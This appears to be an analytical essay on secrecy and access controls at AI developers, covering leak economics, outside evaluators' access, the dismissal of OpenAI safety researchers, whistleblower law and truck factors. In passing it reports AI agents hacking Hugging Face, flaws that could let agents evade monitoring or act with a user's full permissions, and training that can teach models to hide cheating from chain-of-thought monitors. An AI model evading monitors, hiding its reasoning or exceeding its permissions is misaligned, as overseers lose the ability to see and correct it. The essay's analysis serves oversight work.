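If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate RAND uses, this takes about 7.6 months. RAND's data end in 2023, and progress may have been faster since then. At a sixfold rate, it would take 4.6 months. A rival can also use more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, that is roughly fifteenfold a year. A rival that kept up with both trends would need 3.1 months.

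These calculations estimate how long the rival takes to reach the company's position today, but by then the company will have advanced further. If both improve at the same rate, the rival remains the same number of months behind until it obtains the missing technique. Insights also accumulate, since a technique such as RLHF stays useful from one generation of models to the next. A company that keeps making discoveries can hold several secrets at once, even if each eventually expires.

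If a company's private discoveries multiply its efficiency by g each year, and each discovery stays secret for S months, its efficiency lead will settle at a factor of g^(S/12). A leak reduces this lead only if it comes before rivals would have found the technique themselves. The table shows the effect when efficiency triples each year.

| Time rivals need to find a technique themselves | Lead if each technique leaks after three months | Lead if nothing leaks |
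| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 1.3 times | 9 times |

One company's private progress is slower than the whole field's, so its real lead would be smaller. Still, the value of restrictions depends on how quickly rivals find the same techniques. If rivals find most of them within four months, restrictions protect very little and are probably not worth a noticeable slowdown. If rivals need two years, leaks destroy most of the company's advantage.

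How long a technique stays secret probably depends on the technique. OpenAI developed o1 inside a tent in 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. RAND lists the idea of a reasoning model among the insights that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which tenting does not prevent. A training trick that leaves no trace in a model's behaviour might stay secret much longer. The argument that secrets soon get out anyway is therefore convincing for ideas that users can see in a finished product, but weak for hidden details of the training recipe.

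The open-model lag, the time before a model that anyone can download matches the best closed model, is a poor measure of leakage. Developers of open models can catch up without leaks by reading papers, making their own discoveries, training on a closed model's answers or using more chips. The lag can also stay long despite many leaks if the thieves lack the chips to use what they took, or if they keep the resulting models private. Release dates are an unreliable basis for measuring the lag, because a closed model may have been in use inside its developer for months before the public saw it.

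### What data would settle the matter

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much its access rules slow research, though whether the rules are worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. If restrictions halve the share of techniques that rivals obtain, as in the earlier example, then with a 2% slowdown they are worthwhile if rivals would otherwise obtain more than about 4% of the company's techniques. With a 25% slowdown, the threshold rises to 40%.

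A company could estimate the slowdown by introducing compartments to its teams in a random order and comparing teams that have them with teams that do not yet. It could record how long teams take to diagnose a failed training run, how many experiments repeat earlier ones, how long staff wait for access and how often a solution comes from outside the team. It should also track how much compute its new techniques save. The amount of code written would be a poor measure, because staff may write more when they cannot see that a colleague has already solved the problem.

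Even a careful experiment could miss a modest effect. If output typically varies by 30% from one team to another, the company would need about 140 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown at the usual significance level. It would need fewer if it compared each team with its own earlier performance. Compartments may also slow the teams that don't have them yet, because those teams can no longer see into the closed projects. Both groups would then get slower, and the difference between them would understate the slowdown.

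Records of who opens which files, like those the Commission proposed, would help fill this gap. Before closing a project, a company could check how often people from other teams used its code and documents. If almost nobody did, the restriction would probably do little harm. File records would not show the kind of help Diven remembered from the colloquium, where someone heard about a problem and happened to have an idea. To find out how often that happens, a company would have to trace its most valuable techniques back to the people who first suggested them, and check whether those people would have been on the access list.

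## The case for keeping safety staff and outside reviewers informed

A company loses time and money when compartments slow down its training team. But it may use or release a dangerous model without realising it if compartments keep information from the people who judge whether the model is safe. Some people therefore accept tight limits for most staff but want safety reviewers inside and outside the company to know how it built the model.

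Supporters of keeping safety staff and outside reviewers informed argue that tests of a finished model show how it behaved, but often not why. Reasoning models such as o1, for example, write out their working in a text known as a chain of thought. Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to read this text for signs that the model plans to cheat or break a rule. This works only if the text reflects the reasoning behind the model's actions.

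Training can break that link. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. A reviewer who sees only the cleaner text might think the model cheats less. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites accidents at Anthropic in which training acted on the chains of thought of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the accident had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning in general. An outsider who knew nothing about the training would probably not have known to ask about its effects.

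A model's architecture also affects how much of its working is visible. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, so it has to write out a long argument to work through it. A design that ran many more internal steps before writing could solve hard problems while showing little of its working.

Reviewers can detect some of this from outside, for example by testing whether a monitor can predict a model's actions from its chain of thought. A poor result would show that monitoring had become less reliable, but reviewers would probably need to know about the model's training or architecture to find out why. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without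 specifying what that means.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had worked with researchers from several companies on a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep chains of thought readable. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why chains of thought had become harder to monitor in models of the Astra class, the company's most capable.

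*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dispute. In summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

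OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to help investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the inquiry, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

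On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had sent disappearing messages to an outside researcher on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

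OpenAI says the three safety researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company also described a pattern of misconduct and said that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. OpenAI's research leaders replied to the researchers' published letter of protest on 9 October, in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

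In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being The Information's source and say they followed the working norms of the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

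Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong. If her account is right, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege and she lost her job as a result.

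Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation. The public also doesn't know who spoke to The Information. The researchers had criticised the industry openly for weeks before they lost their jobs. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This fits OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, but the company may still have lost patience. The company's written policy on contact with outside investigators, and any record of what it authorised, would be better evidence. The messages that disappeared might have settled the matter either way.

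The dispute is weak evidence that access rules hid a hazard from OpenAI's safety staff, because the three knew enough about the new architectures to object to them. It is better evidence of what happens when such staff discuss their work with outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and he wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. He has an obvious stake, but clear rules would also help a company worried about leaks.

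### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

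Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs permission to publish.

METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic excluded architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak. The concern is reasonable, since even a short description of an architecture can be valuable, but the exclusion also covers the subject that worried the three OpenAI researchers. METR could still measure how well monitors work on Anthropic's current models, but it could less easily judge whether a design still in development will make monitors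 less effective.

### OpenAI's pilot and the November agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises.

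The outside reviewers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The pilot is the best public evidence here that outsiders with deep access can find problems a developer has missed. However, the reviewers were studying a monitoring system, so the pilot does not show that they needed the training recipe.

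OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators also agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own, so readers cannot judge how much any missing material matters. At Anthropic, METR can at least tell readers that it objects to redactions.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's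 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would get source code, training data and intermediate versions of models "based on what each evaluation needs", which is close to a need-to-know rule for reviewers.

Critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has a list of approved staff, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

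OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

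More access would not solve every problem with these reviews. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, and Mother Jones reports they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong or left out key details. More time might have helped that inquiry as much as more access.

### Legal protection for disclosure

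Staff who think their company is hiding a danger may be able to report it to the government. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to protect people who raise such concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

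California has since filled part of this gap. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer may not retaliate against someone for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send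 monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

SB 53 does not list METR, Redwood or journalists as recipients, so it would not protect an employee who gave one of them a confidential design. It would not clearly protect an employee who reported that a planned architecture will be harder to monitor, because that danger may be too uncertain to count as specific and substantial. Strict need-to-know controls could also keep an employee from learning enough to have reasonable cause to believe a danger exists.

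Other measures are broader in some respects. The EU's general whistleblower rules also cover contractors and former staff, and its AI Act extends those rules to breaches of the Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. It might therefore protect an employee who reported that too many people could read a training recipe.

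### Confidential reports to regulators

A regulator can also ask for information routinely, without waiting for an employee to come forward. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage risks from the models they use internally and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a developer's plan and that companies have wide discretion over what to report.

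One proposal is for developers to split each report in two. They would publish a summary of the evidence about misbehaviour by AI systems and send the evidence about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone get round them. The annex would give approximate numbers of staff with each level of access and describe how the company vets people for high-risk roles. It would also cover security violations, the number of people the company had flagged as possible risks, and the results of tests in which specialists act as malicious insiders.

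This would let a regulator compare companies that now reveal little about their internal controls. But Delaney and colleagues are concerned with insiders who misuse or sabotage models or steal their weights, so their access counts cover people who can run, modify or copy a model. To cover training secrets, a developer would also have to estimate how many people know each important technique, which is harder because a colleague can pass on a technique in conversation. Regulators would need enough expertise to question the figures, and would themselves have to protect the annex.

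California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November that the full extent of its violations and of the future risk was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the claim. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will continue to share information with his office.

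### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Informing more people can also protect against abuse of power. If only five people know a company's full training recipe, they could train a model to serve their own interests, for example by hiding information from the board or ignoring misconduct by a particular executive. Other staff might use the model every day without noticing, because they would not know what had gone into its training. The danger grows as models become more capable. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The most capable systems might then stay inside the company, where a few people would control them and few others would know what they could do.

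The risk that secrecy concentrates power is speculative, and wider knowledge would not necessarily prevent it, because employees who understand a recipe may have no authority to stop its use. A leak can also concentrate power by giving the recipe to an authoritarian government or a criminal group. The argument therefore supports access for a few independent readers more than access for the whole company. Those readers would need to be chosen by someone other than the executives they are checking, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators.

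### Which reviewers need which facts

Security staff reply that every added reader could leak, however good the reason for adding them. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a year, as assumed earlier, adding six reviewers would raise the risk only from 4.9% to 5.4% for a secret already known to 50 people, but would more than double it for a secret known to five.

Evaluators also carry risks. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy there could learn about two rivals. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. People also move between organizations in this small field. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic earlier in his career, and Greenblatt has moved from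 Redwood to METR.

Reviewers do not all need the same facts, though. The table gives one plausible way to divide them.

| What the reviewer has to find out | What they need to see | What the company could usually withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can agents evade the monitoring system? | Monitoring code, agents' permissions, activity logs | Architecture and training recipe |
| Did training teach the model to hide its reasoning? | What training rewarded, sample data, versions of the model from during the run | Methods that only make training cheaper |
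| Will a new design be harder to monitor? | How much reasoning the model can do without writing it down | Exact equations and settings |
| Does the company keep its safety commitments? | Incident records, internal messages, private interviews with staff | Most technical methods |
| Could an insider steal training secrets? | Access lists, vetting procedures, past violations | The content of the secrets |

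Most of these reviews can be done without the secrets competitors most want. A ban on sharing architecture details hinders reviews of new designs the most, but even then most reviewers may need to know only one property of the design. Internal safety staff have a stronger claim to the details because they can influence a design before the company trains a model with it, and because they often have to work out which questions to ask.

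A reviewer who receives only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it. A company could reduce this problem by letting one or two outside specialists read the full design on its premises and confirm the summary for everyone else. METR (2025) did something similar for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, reading the drafts with and without redactions and concluding that the redactions were justified on balance. The public had to take METR's word for this, but did not have to rely on Anthropic's assurance alone.

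## How much of the training pipeline one employee can see

Sharing a secret with six outside reviewers makes little difference if a thousand employees can already read it, but a large difference if only five can. People who want to restrict secrets often assume the number is nearer a thousand, as Aschenbrenner did. Defenders of wide access can reply that most engineers never look at most of what they are allowed to read. Both may be right, because many employees may have permission to read a secret that few of them know.

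### Permitted, opened and remembered

A company's access settings determine what each employee is allowed to open, and good logs show what each employee has opened. The company has no record of what an employee could reproduce from memory.

Employees usually know less than their permissions allow them to see, because they have little time to read. Suppose a company's repository contains 20 million lines of code, and an engineer reads 300 lines an hour for two hours every working day. After 230 working days, the engineer will have read 138,000 lines, or about 0.7% of the total, and forgotten much of what they read.

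Even so, the engineer may remember the most important part. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario called AI 2027, Dean (2025) asks whether a thief could get more than one of the ten most useful kilobytes of a company's information from the past month. One kilobyte is about 170 words of English, which most people could memorize in an evening. By Dean's figures, a thief stealing the weights would have to move about 2 terabytes a month, two billion times as much as one kilobyte.

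Dean assumed in April 2025 that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He cites no survey or count for that number, and he treats having permission to see something as nearly the same as remembering it. An engineer with broad permissions may know one project in detail, a few others in outline and the rest only by name. They may also know a technique from a project they have no permission to open, because a colleague explained it to them.

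Permission matters more when an outsider takes over an employee's account, because the attacker can open anything the account can open, including files its owner never looked at. The account's permissions therefore limit what the attacker can reach, unless the attacker can use it to get into other accounts or systems. NDTV reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and stole information about GPT-4. OpenAI says the break-in exposed only Slack channels that all staff could read. If so, every employee had permission to read the stolen information, even if few had done so.

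### The Reuters report on OpenAI

A Reuters investigation of security at OpenAI, published in November 2026 and carried by NDTV, relies mainly on five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository that many teams share, so anyone who could read the code could see into many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, where some employees feared a determined person could find crucial information.

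Some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees later took their worries to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure.

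OpenAI replied that it has separate, restricted repositories, that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The sources and the company could both be right, because the sources partly describe past practice and "many projects" may not include the most valuable parts of the training recipe. For example, an engineer might be able to read the code that runs an optimiser while the settings that make it work well are kept in a separate repository. Reuters does not say how many employees can open the monorepo or the restricted repositories, or which stages of the pipeline each contains, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the recipe one person could open.

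*Reflections on OpenAI*, by an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and left in mid-2025, supports parts of the Reuters account. He describes a "giant monorepo" and a company that ran almost entirely on Slack, with several workspaces that had different permissions. He says that OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. The company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there, so anything open to every employee would have been visible to about three times as many people by the end.

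He also describes what he learned about training large models "at a high-level". Researchers try ideas in small experiments, adjust both the algorithms and the mix of data, and put the promising changes into a bigger run. For the largest runs, the problem becomes getting many machines to work together. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this. However, he had promised readers not to reveal trade secrets, so after a year with the monorepo he may have known much more than his essay shows.

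According to Reuters, the OpenAI monorepo's size and density may once have deterred attackers. AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that this took them less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 worth of AI use. That cost is within the budget of RAND's second-lowest class of attacker.

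One person told Reuters that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. In early November, OpenAI announced another security drive and rewards of up to $172,000 for outsiders who report flaws. The announcement, which Mediafax reproduces, is about finding weaknesses before attackers do and does not mention how much OpenAI's own staff can read.

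### Evidence from other developers

The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. In 2023 Amodei described a rule limiting who knows each compute multiplier, but he gave no numbers. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Infobae adds that some of the messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or model weights.

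If Cathedral's account is accurate, someone could read staff discussions of advanced models at Anthropic without access to the code. Cathedral sells security services and gains from making the break-in sound serious. Neither side has said how many Anthropic employees could read the same messages, so the incident does not show whether the company's need-to-know rule was working.

We found no similar account of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though one may exist. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. The case shows that one person could collect a great deal there, but not how much of a training recipe the pages covered. We can't safely assume that the other developers resemble OpenAI or that they are stricter.

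### What each role has to see

Neither Reuters nor RAND describes what each kind of employee at an AI developer can access. Except where a source is named, the following account is inferred from what the work involves.

Staff who curate data need to see the raw sources, the filters and the proportions of each kind of text. They also need results from small training runs to tell whether a change to the data helped. They don't need the optimiser's settings or the software that spreads a run across machines. RAND's Dr Chen is in this position, since she only has to know how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data.

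Pretraining researchers probably need the widest view. They choose the architecture and the optimiser settings together, because a setting that suits one design can ruin another. They also need to know the data mix well enough to recognise problems caused by bad text, and the infrastructure well enough to recognise a faulty machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights from pretraining often require broad access within research teams.

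A post-training researcher starts with a model that someone else has pretrained. The researcher needs the preference data, the rules for rewarding the model and a good idea of the model's weaknesses, but not the filters that selected the pretraining text. The researcher's code has to load the model, though, and the model's files show how many layers it has and how large they are. Hiding the weights' origins from this team is therefore much easier than hiding the architecture.

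Infrastructure engineers also see the architecture, because they have to divide the model's calculations among thousands of chips. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who recalled that training GPT-4.5 took more computing power than one cluster of machines could provide. The company had to train across several clusters and combine many streams of work in a short time. An engineer on such a project needs to know how large each calculation is and how often the machines exchange results, but not what the training text contains. The same engineer may have administrator rights over machines that store everything, so the gap between what an employee is allowed to open and what they know is probably especially wide in this role.

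Evaluators mostly need the model, the tests and the record of earlier failures. They also need to check whether test questions appeared in the training data, since that would make the scores meaningless. A search tool that returns only yes or no could let them check without seeing the data. Safety evaluators sometimes need more, for instance when they suspect that training has taught a model to hide its reasoning.

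Managers decide which techniques go into the next large training run. For most decisions, they need to know how much each technique helps and what resources it requires, but not the equations behind it. However, *Reflections on OpenAI* describes the best research managers as people who connect many research efforts and combine them in a larger training run. A manager who does this well may know something about every component of the run.

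Three of these six roles need to know at least part of the architecture to do their daily work, or four if managers are choosing between designs. But a company could probably restrict knowledge of its data filters to the people who maintain them and the few who investigate failed runs.

### The smallest group that holds the recipe

One way to combine these details into a single figure is to count the people in the smallest group that together knows the complete recipe. A thief would have to recruit at least that many people to get all of it.

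The table shows who could reproduce each part of an invented company's recipe under two sets of rules. The recipe has five components, and the company has one person in each of the six roles.

| Component | Under wide access | Under narrow access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data selection | Data curator, pretraining researcher, research director | Data curator |
| Architecture | Pretraining researcher, post-training researcher, infrastructure engineer, research director | Pretraining researcher, post-training researcher, infrastructure engineer |
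| Pretraining settings | Pretraining researcher, research director | Pretraining researcher |
| Post-training method | Post-training researcher, evaluator, research director | Post-training researcher |
| Infrastructure methods | Infrastructure engineer, pretraining researcher | Infrastructure engineer |

With wide access, no employee knows all five components, but four of the 15 possible pairs know the complete recipe between them. The pretraining researcher lacks only the post-training method, which any of three colleagues could supply. The research director lacks only the infrastructure methods, which the infrastructure engineer could supply.

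With narrow access, it takes at least four employees to see the whole training pipeline between them: the data curator, the pretraining researcher, the post-training researcher and the infrastructure engineer. The company cannot raise this minimum to five without changing somebody's job, because the pretraining researcher needs access to both the architecture and the pretraining settings.

These figures measure what employees can remember, and the figures for what they have permission to open could be quite different. To start a training run, somebody has to combine the components in working code and a settings file. If one engineer's account can open all of that, one person has access to the complete recipe, even if no employee could write down more than half of it from memory. A company that relies on its staff not knowing each other's work may still lose the whole recipe through one stolen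 password.

### Truck factors in software engineering

Narrow access also makes the company in this example more dependent on individual employees. Four of the five components are each known to only one person, so if the data curator resigns, nobody left can explain how the filters work. With wide access, at least two people know each component, and the remaining staff would still know the whole recipe after any one employee left.

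Software engineers call a related measure the truck factor, which is the number of people who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before a project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub from the history of changes to their files. They gave each developer a score for every file:

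score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. A developer counted as an author of the file if their score was at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score. If a file's creator and a colleague each made ten changes, they would score 5.26 and 4.16, and both would be authors. A colleague who made only one change after the creator's ten would score 2.69 and would not be an author.

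The study then removed the developer who was an author of the most files, and repeated this until fewer than half the files had an author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed. It was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. The Linux operating system had the highest, at 57.

Avelino and colleagues checked their estimates by asking the projects' developers. Of those who answered clearly, 84% agreed at least partly that the study had identified the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over, and two projects had carried on after losing their main author. The method is therefore better at finding who wrote the code than at predicting what happens when they leave.

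The results also depend on which files a study counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when the study included the thousands of short installation scripts that volunteers had contributed. Without those scripts, it was two. A count of everything in an AI company's monorepo could be just as misleading, since most of the code may be unrelated to how the company trains its models.

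Avelino and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to closed-source software. An open project can recruit a replacement from the public, and that person can read all of the code before starting. Some people who leave also return, and *Myth* (2024) cites research that put the chance of this at between 35% and 55%. A researcher who leaves an AI developer for a rival is unlikely to come back to explain an old setting, and outsiders cannot study the code in advance. Depending on one person is therefore riskier for an AI company than for an open project.

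The truck factor is also a poor measure of secrecy. It counts people who have changed a file enough to maintain it, but anyone who has read the file and remembers the idea could leak it, and a technique with one author could have 500 readers.

### How many people should know each part

Continuity is easier, but secrecy harder, when many people know each component of the training pipeline. Secrecy also depends on the smallest number of employees who together know every component, and is easier to maintain when that number is large.

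A short calculation shows how severe the conflict is. Suppose each person who knows a component has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, as before, and a 10% chance of leaving. Suppose also that people act independently and the company trains no replacements that year.

| People who know the component | Chance that one of them leaks it | Chance that they all leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
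| 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 4.9% | Negligible |

When three people know about a component instead of one, the company is a hundred times less likely to lose that knowledge, and the chance of a leak rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Beyond about five people, telling more gives almost no further protection against losing it. A company that tells 50 people therefore needs some other reason, such as that they use the knowledge in their daily work or that the company hopes one of them will improve the component.

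The percentages in the second column are too optimistic if people leave together. A rival that hires a whole team takes everyone who knows the component, however large the team is. The company could guard against this by giving one person outside the team the same knowledge, but if that person already knows another component, the smallest complete group may shrink. In the invented company with narrow access, teaching the data curator's work to the infrastructure engineer would reduce that group from four to three, while hiring a second data curator would leave it at four.

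Written records are another solution. When Avelino and colleagues asked how a project could survive the loss of its main developers, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions compared with 15 for an active community. At an AI company, a good document preserves knowledge after everyone who had it has left, but it also lets a thief with one stolen account read an explanation that might otherwise have taken several conversations to get. Unlike an employee's memory, however, the document can have access controls.

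### What access logs could show

An AI developer could answer much of this question from its own records. For each component of the recipe, it could count the accounts permitted to open the files, the people who opened them in the past 90 days and the people who changed them. If the counts were 2,000, 150 and 40, the company could withdraw the 1,850 unused permissions, or 92.5% of the total. Few people would notice at first, although some would later need the files and have to ask for access.

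Git, the software that many companies use to manage code, normally copies a whole repository to an engineer's computer. A log on the server would then show that the engineer had downloaded every file, but not which ones they had read. To find that out, a company would need records from the engineer's own machine, which some staff would regard as surveillance. It would also have to distinguish files that people opened from files that automated tools opened for them.

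Dean defines an employee with privileged access as someone authorised to see more than a tenth of the 20 most useful kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Using this threshold would make the counts easier to compare, and a company could also apply it to what employees had opened. Either way, the company would first have to identify the 20 most useful kilobytes, and the resulting list would be extremely valuable to a thief.

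Logs do not record what employees remember, so the company would have to test them. It could ask a random sample of staff to describe a component without notes, on a secure computer, and have a specialist judge whether a competent rival could rebuild the component from each answer. If 20 out of 100 people gave a good enough answer, the share among all staff would probably be between about 13% and 29%. The company should delete the answers afterwards.

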